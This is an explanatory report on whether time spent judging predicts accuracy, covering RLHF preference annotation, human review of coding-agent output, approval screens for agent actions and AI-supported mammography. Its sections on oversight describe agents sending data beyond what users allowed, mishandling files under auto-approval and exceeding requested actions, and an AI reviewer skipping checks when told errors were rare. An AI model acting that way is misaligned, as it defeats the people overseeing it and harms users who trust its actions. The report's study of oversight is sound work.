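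In 2010, the patent office gave all examiners two more hours per application, whether or not they had been promoted, and secondary drug patents then did better on the researchers' measures of validity. This is consistent with the promotion evidence. That year the office also changed how examiners earned work credits and how it appraised their performance, so the extra hours may not account for all of the improvement.

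Giving examiners more time for every application would be expensive, but Frakes and Wasserman (2017) calculated that savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the additional salaries. They estimated that giving all examiners as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would lead to 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. With a fixed budget, applicants would wait longer.

Time pressure remains a problem. In a 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), patent examiners in focus groups said that the patent office's emphasis on volume could make their work less thorough. The office gave quality more weight in performance appraisals in 2021, but it didn't evaluate whether patents improved.

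Evaluators may need less time if they have better information. In the drug-patent study, Frakes and Wasserman found that promotions harmed examiners' decisions less when the US examiner could have seen the European office's search report on the same invention. That report could supply some of the prior art that a hurried examiner would otherwise have missed.

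## What does response time show in preference annotation for language models?

Patent examiners tend to make worse decisions when they have less time, but in preference annotation a short response time is harder to interpret. Quality-control rules like the ten-second minimum discard a choice made in eight seconds as careless, while several recent training methods treat the same choice as a sign of a strong preference and give it extra influence on the reward model.

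Fast clicks can reflect either carelessness or an easy choice. Suppose annotators make 1,000 clicks, 100 of them careless and random. Of the 200 clicks made in under ten seconds, 80 are careless and 120 are careful choices between answers where one is plainly worse. Deleting all 200 would remove most of the careless clicks, but also 120 of the clearest judgments in the dataset. Giving them extra weight would amplify both the clear judgments and the random clicks.

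### How careless clicks distort a reward model

The coin-flip model that Liu and colleagues use in *How Humans Help LLMs* predicts what carelessness does to the data. If η (eta) is the probability that an annotator judges a comparison carefully, and careful people pick answer A with probability *p*, the expected share of clicks for A is:

η*p* + (1 − η)/2

Suppose annotators pick A 80% of the time when they are careful, but are careful on only 70% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest. Careful choices of A make up 56% of all choices (0.7 × 0.8) and random ones add 15% (0.3 × 0.5), so A is chosen 71% of the time instead of 80%.

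In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people pick A. Odds of 80 to 20 give a gap of 1.39, and odds of 71 to 29 give 0.90, so a reward model that learns from the second odds instead of the first learns a gap about 35% too small.

Strong preferences suffer more. The table keeps η at 0.7.

| Careful people who pick A | Share of all clicks for A | True gap | Learned gap | Reduction |
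|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 30% |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 2.94 | 1.48 | 50% |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 | 63% |

A's share of the clicks can't exceed 85%, however strong the preference for A, because half of the random clicks go to B. A 95% preference and a 99% preference would therefore produce nearly the same training data for a reward model.

Most clicks still favour A whenever most careful people do, but establishing that preference takes more clicks. For close comparisons, the number needed grows as 1/η², so an organiser needs about twice as many at η = 0.7 as at η = 1.

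Smaller score gaps also reduce how much people's preferences change the language model in the later stage of RLHF. Developers usually penalise the model at that stage for moving too far from its starting point, and the penalty counts for relatively more when the gaps are too small.

Liu and colleagues assume for simplicity that η is the same for every comparison, but annotators may be more likely to skip reading long answers. Suppose that in two comparisons, one of short answers and one of long answers, annotators choose A 80% of the time when they are careful and pick at random when they aren't. If they are careful 90% of the time with the short answers and 50% with the long ones, A gets 77% of the clicks in the short comparison and 65% in the long one. The gap in reward that the reward model learns would then be almost twice as large for the short answers, although the true preferences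 are equally strong.

Choosing at random is also a fairly mild kind of carelessness because it favours neither answer. If careless annotators instead tend to click on the longer answer, their errors favour length, and the reward model learns that preference.

An organiser can't work out η from a 71% share alone, because careful people who split 71 to 29 would produce the same clicks. Response times might help distinguish disagreement among careful people from careless clicking.

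Label noise seems to harm the finished model. Liu and colleagues reproduce results from Gao and colleagues (2024) that relate the share of noisy preference labels to trained models' performance at summarisation and dialogue. Liu and colleagues describe performance as highly sensitive to this noise but call the exact relationship unclear. Developers can rarely trace a weakness in the finished model to one annotator's work, because they pool labels from many people and often add AI-generated data.

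### Time as a measure of preference strength

A click records which answer someone preferred, but not how strongly. Most methods that use response time to estimate the strength of that preference rely on the drift-diffusion model. In this model, the drift rate represents the difference in value between the two answers, and a larger difference leads to a faster decision.

Response time is most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice. With a threshold of 1, people choose A 98.2% of the time at a drift rate of 2 and 99.97% of the time at a drift rate of 4. Fifty choices on each comparison would produce about one vote for B in the first case and probably none in the second, which is too small a difference to learn from. But the average decision time falls by about half, from 0.48 units to 0.25.

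*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* estimates preference strength by dividing the average choice by the average decision time, counting A as +1 and B as −1. In the example, this recovers the values 2 and 4. The paper applies the estimate to a linear bandit, in which a system chooses which pair of options to show next to try to find the person's favourite within a time limit. "Linear" means that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. In the paper's simulations, using decision time helped most when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when they were weak.

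This estimate requires an average response time for each pair, which is hard to get when a dataset has only one click per pair. Reward models are also neural networks rather than weighted sums. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) addresses both problems by training one model to predict how long each comparison should take and another to estimate rewards.

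Errors in the predicted times can carry over to the reward estimates. Suppose the true reward gap is 2 and the average time is 0.48 units, but the time model predicts 0.60. Dividing the average choice by that prediction gives a gap of about 1.6, which is 20% too small. Sawarni and colleagues therefore start with a rough reward estimate and use it to correct for the difference between actual and predicted times. If the rough estimate is 1.8, the corrected gap is about 1.96, which is 2% too small. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the predicted time and the rough reward estimate, so it is small if either is fairly accurate.

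*ResponseRank* uses only the order of response times and does not predict the times themselves. It sorts comparisons into groups within which times should be comparable, such as those by the same annotator. Within each group, it trains the reward model to assign larger reward gaps to comparisons that took less time. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, the first should get the larger gap, but not by any particular amount. A group with only one comparison gives the same result as ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so developers can mix data with and without times.

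All these methods can use response time to refine estimates of a shared set of preferences. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider annotators whose preferences differ. Suppose three quarters of them mildly prefer A (a drift rate of 0.5) and the rest strongly prefer B (a drift rate of 2 towards B). The average preference favours B, because the minority's preference is four times as strong. But A gets about 55% of the clicks, and collecting more clicks wouldn't reveal that the average favours B.

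Response times can help reveal a population's average preference because people in the minority decide in 0.48 time units on average, while those in the majority take 0.92. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each click based on how long it took. If the model is correct and everyone has the same threshold, the weighted average of the clicks equals the population's average preference. The method works without identifying who made each click, even if each person contributes only one.

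The weights rise steeply for fast answers. With a threshold of 1, their formula gives the following values:

| Decision time | Weight of the click |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

A click after 0.1 units therefore counts almost 60 times as much as one after a full unit. Genuine answers that fast are rare, because even with a drift rate of 1, only about one in 200 decisions would take less than 0.1 units. If some annotators click at random without reading, their clicks could easily outnumber the genuine answers in that range. The random clicks would tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but each would add a lot of noise.

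Careless clicks could also distort the estimated threshold, because Echenique and colleagues estimate it from response times using a formula that gives the shortest times the most weight. An organiser would need some protection against careless clicks before relying on a method like this, but discarding every answer faster than a set minimum would also remove the genuine answers with the largest weights.

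### Real and simulated times

The four methods have much stronger support from simulations than from people comparing model answers.

| Method | What came from people | What the researchers simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* | Choices and times in three datasets, used to fit a model of each participant | The choices and times from which the system learned | Fewer wrong final picks than with choices alone, in all three datasets |
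| Sawarni and colleagues | Image prompts from an online preference dataset | All choices and times | More accurate rewards than with choices alone |
| *ResponseRank*, synthetic tests | Nothing | Options, choices and times | Equalled choice-only training with 61% to 83% of the data |
| *ResponseRank*, language-model test | Choices and times from people comparing model answers | Nothing | Times performed poorly as a strength signal |
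| Echenique and colleagues | 13,793 choices and times from 98 people choosing between rewards now and later | Separate synthetic tests | Closer to the average preference than with choices alone |

Simulations can show that a method recovers preferences when people behave as the model assumes, but not whether annotators do behave that way. Sawarni and colleagues used an existing reward model to supply the "true" preferences for the images and the drift-diffusion model to generate every click and response time. The simulated response times therefore included no interruptions, such as an annotator stopping to answer the phone.

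The bandit study fitted its model to real behaviour, but its simulated participants also followed that model. According to the study's conclusion, response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

Echenique and colleagues applied their method to real response times. Participants chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one a day to a year later. The researchers estimated each participant's preferences from all of that person's choices and averaged the estimates. They then tested how well each method could recover that average from a sample of anonymous choices.

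Closeness was measured by the cosine similarity between the estimated and target preferences, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, while adding response times raised the similarity to 0.998 with 5,000 clicks. The angle between the estimated and target preferences therefore fell from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. This is a real improvement, but choices alone had already come close. The task also had only two features, the size of the reward and the delay, and required very little reading.

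The language-model test in *ResponseRank* is much closer to ordinary preference annotation. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations per comparison. MultiPref includes response times, which Echenique and colleagues say standard preference datasets don't yet record.

The researchers compared each annotator's times only with that person's other times and grouped comparisons by text length, but response time was still not a useful sign of preference strength. Agreement among the four annotators was a much better one. When the method gave larger gaps to comparisons on which more annotators agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, than it did with ordinary training. It also matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer comparisons.

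Annotators had also stated whether each preference was slight or clear. Using those statements raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

A version of *ResponseRank* that ranked comparisons at random beat the main ordinary model on held-out MultiPref data, but showed no such benefit on RewardBench 2. The random ranking contained no information about preference strength, so the gain probably came from the training procedure, which may have reduced overfitting. Beating an ordinary model is therefore not enough to show that response times help. A method that uses them should also beat the same method with random or shuffled times. In the synthetic tests, shuffling the times made *ResponseRank* clearly worse.

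The researchers suspect that the MultiPref times failed because annotators did more than choose an answer. They also rated how strong their preference was, judged the answers on separate qualities and gave justifications, all of which may have added to the recorded time. If so, times from a simpler task might work better. The explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Ordinary differences in how people read long answers could also have hidden the signal.

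Measuring agreement requires more judgments than measuring response time because several people have to judge the same pair, but it handles careless clicks better. If four annotators click at random, they will usually disagree, so a method based on agreement would give the comparison a small gap, whereas a method based on time would treat four fast random clicks as four strong preferences.

### What annotators read before they choose

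Recording what annotators read can help explain their response times. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people per pair. The page blurred all the text, and participants moved the mouse over words to reveal them. The dataset, PreferRead, records which words each person uncovered, for how long and in what order.

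People returned to a part they had already read in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and the rejected one in 25%. Among people who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last, which suggests they were checking it before submitting.

They also skipped more of the rejected answer, mostly towards the end. This is sensible if the earlier part contained a serious mistake, but they would miss any improvement later in the answer. A short reading time can therefore reflect either a reasonable decision to stop reading or a lack of effort.

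Re-reading was more common when annotators agreed, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common when they disagreed. Both take extra time, so an organiser who recorded only the total time could not tell a final check from what may be indecision.

Annotators who disagreed also spent about 7% longer on each word of the answers than those who agreed (338 milliseconds compared with 315). Both groups uncovered almost the same share of the words (57% and 58%). Slow reading may therefore indicate that the answers were closely matched, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but a 7% difference in averages is far too small to identify individual doubtful choices.

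De Langis and colleagues suggest that organisers could flag people who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, and unusually fast readers as possibly careless. The averages in their data point the other way, since re-reading and faster reading were each associated with agreement. Extremely fast readers could still be careless, but the researchers had already removed trials in which people uncovered less than a tenth of the words, where carelessness would be easiest to see.

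Blurred text also makes reading slower and less natural. Some participants in a pilot study complained about the pace, while others said seeing only a little text at a time helped them focus. The same people might skim more on an ordinary page.

Changing how answers are displayed can improve judgments. DxHF, the interface that Shi and colleagues tested, shows answers claim by claim, fades the less relevant claims, and links similar ones across the two answers. Its designers hoped this would make comparisons better and quicker. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points, but evaluators took 18 seconds longer per comparison.

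The benefit was greater when annotators were unsure, and their accuracy was then 6.4% higher than on the ordinary interface. In a smaller test with 36 people, ranking claims by relevance helped participants focus on key information, and linking claims made comparison easier. The format works better for judging factual or practical answers than for judging tone or style, which depends on reading the answer as a whole.

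These results also make time harder to use as a measure of preference strength. If an organiser switched to DxHF halfway through a project, the later choices would take longer on average, and a method that pooled all the times would incorrectly score them as weaker preferences. *ResponseRank* could avoid this by grouping comparisons by interface. Any other change to the page or the instructions could create the same problem.

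### Good judgments without a right answer

Whether a fast click is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to learn from it. Suppose two answers give different maximum safe doses of a painkiller. At least one is wrong, and an annotator who confidently picks a wrong one in five seconds has made a bad judgment. A method that gives faster choices more weight would increase the influence of that mistake.

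If both answers give a correct dose but the developer's guidelines require a warning about other medicines, annotators should prefer the answer with the warning, even if they find it tedious. A quick choice may reflect a strong personal preference that the developer asked them to set aside.

If two answers differ only in tone, the developer may want to know the annotator's own preference, which no expert can overrule. A quick choice can be useful evidence of how strongly the annotator feels. Judgment quality here means that each choice reflects a real preference and that the annotators as a group represent the model's users.

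Even then, the developer has to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. In the earlier example, a majority mildly prefers A and a minority strongly prefers B. Echenique and colleagues target the average strength of preference, which favours B. A developer who thinks each person should have an equal vote would choose A and would have no reason to let response times change the result.

The averaging approach also depends on comparing how strongly different people feel. Suppose a hasty annotator has a threshold of 1 and a cautious one has a threshold of 1.5, and both prefer A with equal strength. Dividing average choice by average time would make the hasty annotator's preference look 50% stronger. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary and discuss possible adjustments, but their main results assume that it doesn't. *ResponseRank* avoids the problem when it compares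 each annotator only with themselves, but it can't then use response times to tell which of two people cares more.

For choices with a right answer, the most useful evidence would compare annotators' response times with their accuracy against expert-verified answers. Existing results instead measure agreement with earlier crowdworkers' preferences (Shi and colleagues), agreement between annotators (de Langis and colleagues), or the performance of the trained reward model (RewardBench 2). An organiser could test this more directly by timing annotators on items with known answers, ranging from obvious to subtle, and comparing the accuracy of fast and slow choices at each level of difficulty.

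When there are no verified answers, other annotators' choices can show roughly how many of the fast clicks are careless. In the opening example, 120 of the 200 fast clicks were careful and 80 were coin flips. If the careful clicks match the majority choice of other annotators 98% of the time and the coin flips match it half the time, the fast clicks as a whole will match it about 79% of the time. That is low for comparisons that are supposed to be easy, so the organiser would know that something was wrong, but not which 80 clicks to distrust.

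## Do people who check AI output for longer catch more errors?

Reviewing a finished piece of AI work differs from choosing between two answers. The reviewer sees a single document, program or request, which usually looks complete and plausible, and has to notice any errors in it. In a detailed study of such reviewers, those who caught the error spent almost twice as long as those who missed it. But some of that time went into fixing the error, and other reviewers spent minutes on checks that could not have exposed it.

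### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. Each person had six short Python tasks. For each task, the agent wrote a function, and the person could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent before handing it over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in another two. In the last two, the defect was silent, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

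Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The link between time spent and fixing the defect remained strong after the researchers accounted for task order and repeated measurements of the same person.

However, the clock ran until the person handed over the code, so the 10.8 minutes include time spent on repairs and retesting. Someone who found the defect after five minutes and spent another five fixing it would have spent no longer checking than someone who missed it. The averages can't show how much of the gap came from time spent checking.

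What people did with the time explains more. The researchers traced how far each person got with each silent defect:

| What happened | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
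| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

Generic checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, a function that was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or trying a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. That test takes very little time once someone has thought of it.

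Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They had become much better at recognising defects, but were no more likely to go beyond the required checks (91%, compared with 92% before). Practice may have helped as much as the feedback, but in either case, counting who did extra checking would not have revealed the improvement.

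In the activity logs, typing speed and mouse movement also did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones. People who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Inactivity in labeling work can mean that someone has barely done the task, but in code review it may be when most of the checking happens.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence, at least for comparing tasks done by the same person. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel that they were thorough.

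### Looking in the right place

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measured both how much effort a reviewer put into checking and where it looked. The reviewer was a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so the results are direct evidence only about AI reviewers. It checked short briefs written by another model, each with nine figures about three companies' finances. Each brief had either no errors or one wrong figure that Lijo had inserted. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours.

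In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts had errors, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified but still checked nothing.

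Every review that included a lookup of a line exposing the error ended in a correction (20 out of 20), and every missed error came from a review with no such lookup. In a separate test, Lijo set the number of lookups. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every figure. More effort helped because each lookup could cover something new, while looking longer at the same correct line would not have caught more errors.

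This suggests the hypothesis that where human reviewers look matters more than how long they look. The coding study is consistent with this, since many participants kept checking without ever testing the requirement that the code violated. But in five of the 35 tasks where participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, they didn't realise what it meant, a kind of failure the language model didn't show. A direct test would give all reviewers the same amount of time and tell a random half which parts carry the most risk.

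Lijo also offers a mathematical model of checking, borrowed from the theory of searching for lost objects. If an error is present and takes κ (kappa) minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is:

1 − e^(−*t*/κ)

If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. In this model, a reviewer always finds more errors with more time, but each extra minute adds fewer than the one before.

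The model also gives the best checking time. Let *q* be the share of outputs with an error, *R* the minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes lost later to a missed error. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* is above κ/(*c* − *R*), which Lijo calls *q*†. Above that point, the best checking time is κ × ln(*q*/*q*†).

Suppose a repair takes ten minutes and a missed error wastes 600. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each output if the AI makes errors 10% of the time, but only 50 seconds if it makes them 1% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of outputs still contain an error after review. If a reviewer's average time falls sharply after the organisation installs a better model, the finished work may therefore be just as reliable as before. The same fall would be a bad sign if the AI had not improved, so review times alone aren't enough to tell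 whether there is a problem.

### Following AI advice

Lijo collects several experiments that compared people with and without AI advice and recorded both time and quality. In one, Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately gave management consultants a business problem that the AI handled badly.

| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
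| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

The groups that finished sooner were wrong more often. This looks like over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that a closer check would have shown to be wrong. But the AI's advice both shortened the work and pointed towards a wrong answer, so we can't tell how accurate the consultants would have been if they had spent 38 minutes with the same advice. Lijo adds that they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment had little consequence for them. In a study by Goh and colleagues, physicians with AI help took about two minutes longer per case than those without it, and their reasoning scored 6.5% higher.

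Giving people more AI material to read can also make them less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labeled items with various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong and showed its evidence, reasoning and judgments together, raters' odds of choosing the correct label were about half their odds without help. For a rater who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 52%. When the AI was wrong but showed no judgments, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Reviewers who spend longer reading a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may become more convinced of that answer.

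Cognitive forcing functions are a more direct attempt to change how people check. These design features make people think before they accept AI advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of them with ordinary AI explanations and showed that they can reduce over-reliance. The researchers also predicted that people would dislike the designs that made them think hardest.

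The question a prompt asks seems to affect how often reviewers miss errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on people reviewing AI-written drafts. Those who got a "what if" prompt missed errors most often, and those who got a prompt about assumptions missed them least. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from people who got no prompt. Making people pause to answer a question therefore doesn't guarantee that they will find more errors.

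### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents that can send email or change files often ask a person for permission before they act. That person may be unable to see an error from the request alone. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step.

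The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
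| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Across the first three screens, people took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests as they got more information. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third, but people decided about five seconds faster with it and approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests instead of 39. The difference in approvals could be chance, because plausible effects range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that faster approval must be worse. With the third screen's log, people probably spent some of their time working out which earlier steps mattered, and the fourth screen showed them those steps directly.

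These comparisons are between screens, so they don't show whether slower decisions were better when the screen was the same. The fourth screen was also weak when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the linked version.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people judge each request more carefully when they get fewer of them. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

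The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. The group with rules also blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that approved everything individually. About 60% of those actions (148) went ahead, and people had personally approved 133 of them when the agent asked. Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

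Ordinary work can involve far more than 18 requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts when tired or in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval despite the risk, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

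In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Someone who studied that prompt for a full minute would learn no more than from a glance, because they would have to open the script to see what it does.

### When there are more outputs than minutes

Even a careful reviewer has only so many minutes. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as a simple constraint:

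number of outputs × minutes per output ≤ total reviewer minutes

Suppose an organisation's AI produces 2,000 outputs a day, and ten reviewers each have six hours to check them. They have 3,600 minutes in total, or 1.8 minutes per output. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can properly check only 720 a day, so they must either leave the other 1,280 unread or check everything less thoroughly. A patent examiner whose office has cut their hours is in roughly the same position.

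Hiring more reviewers helps only for a limited time if the volume keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling the number of reviewers to twenty would raise the time available per output from 1.8 to 3.6 minutes, but if the workload grows by 30% a year, it would fall back to 1.8 minutes after 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption. Naito also argues more broadly that review becomes a formality once volume stays above capacity, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs data.

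In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's likely weaknesses. Some also focused on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though there is no particular reason to expect errors there. The researchers studied participants' experience and did not compare how many wrong grades each approach caught.

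Lijo's search formula can be used to estimate how many more errors reviewers might catch by concentrating on fewer outputs. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 outputs contain an error that takes five minutes to find on average. If reviewers spend 1.8 minutes on every output, they catch about 30 errors. Suppose an automatic screen then flags 200 outputs that contain 80 of the errors. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each flagged output and ignored the rest, they would catch about 69 errors, more than twice as many, in 44% less time.

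Reading everything quickly would have been better if the flagged outputs had contained fewer than 35 of the 100 errors. The reviewers also can't tell how many errors the screen missed unless they read some of the unflagged outputs. They could use their spare 1,600 minutes to check a random 160 of these. They would find only one or two more errors on average, but would have some warning if the screen were much worse than they thought.

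### Fewer readings and more cancers found

A large medical trial shows that less total reading can accompany better results in practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 Swedish women who had mammograms, X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. The trial randomly assigned them to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to screening with AI support.

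AI support raised the share of cancers that screening detected from 73.8% to 80.5%. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the improvement did not come from calling back more healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report interim results from about 80,000 of the women. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or higher. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the ordinary group.

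The trial could drop so many second readings because the scores were good at separating examinations with cancer from those without. Examinations that scored 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored from 1 to 7.

Giving low-risk examinations one reader instead of two explains why radiologists did fewer readings. It can't by itself explain why they found more cancers, because high-risk examinations had two readers in both groups. The additional detections must have come from something else the AI changed, such as the marks on the images or closer attention to examinations with a high score. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less suspicious of the others. The trial tested the whole system, so it can't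 separate these effects.

It also counted readings but did not time them. At an assumed 50 examinations an hour, the saving would be 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, or less if radiologists spent longer on the high-risk examinations. A smaller study described in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, measured reading time. With AI help, readers detected 86% of cancers instead of 83%, and their reading times were almost the same (146 and 149 seconds). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader with an AI reduced reading time by 32% and increased cancer detection by 17.7%.

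Screening is unusually well suited to redirecting effort. The radiologists were mostly very experienced, they looked at one kind of image for one disease, and later diagnoses revealed many of the cancers they had missed. An organisation that reviews general-purpose AI output may have no similar way to check whether its risk scores are accurate.

### Review time as evidence of compliance

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems used for high-risk purposes. According to Naito, Article 14 requires the people responsible to be able to monitor the system and to detect and address anomalies. An organisation may want to use its review logs to show that this oversight happened.

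Very short review times can be strong evidence that the reviewer didn't read the output. A reviewer who approved a three-page decision every two seconds can't have read those decisions. An auditor can also check whether an organisation's reviewers had enough time for the reviews it reports. Ten reviewers with 3,600 minutes between them can't have spent five minutes on each of 2,000 outputs, because that would have taken 10,000 minutes. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the decisions were right to make these checks, but should first allow for outputs that a reviewer can properly approve or reject at a glance.

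A long review time is much weaker evidence that oversight worked. The people who missed silent defects in the coding study spent nearly six minutes per task on average, usually did more than the required checks and felt confident in the result. Most of those reviews would look diligent in an audit log. The log also can't show whether the reviewer had the authority to stop a decision. Faas and colleagues cite a theory that effective overseers need that authority, as well as enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly.

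Better records would include what the reviewer opened, which tests they ran, what they changed or refused, and how many deliberately planted faults they caught. For the refund defect, an entry showing that the reviewer had tested a charge with an equal refund would be better evidence of a good check than five extra minutes of review time, though it wouldn't show whether they understood the result.

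A rule that treated more review time as better compliance could also discourage improvements. The Swedish screening programme cut readings by 44% while its radiologists found a larger share of the cancers, but under such a rule its oversight would have appeared to weaken.

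## Should judgments be weighted or filtered by effort?

Once several people have judged the same items, an organiser can use effort signals to give some judgments more weight or to throw some out. Either step helps only if the signals contain information about accuracy that the organiser doesn't already have.

In a hypothetical group of 100 annotators answering yes-or-no questions that have right answers, 80 are careful and get 85% right. The other 20 guess and get 50% right, so the average accuracy is 78%. The organiser can see how quickly each person works but not who is guessing.

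### The best weight for a judgment

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that annotators make their mistakes independently. A "yes" from someone with accuracy *p* then multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by *p*/(1 − *p*). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the organiser can give each person a weight of

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

add up the weights on each side and choose the heavier side. No other way of combining the votes gets more answers right on average.

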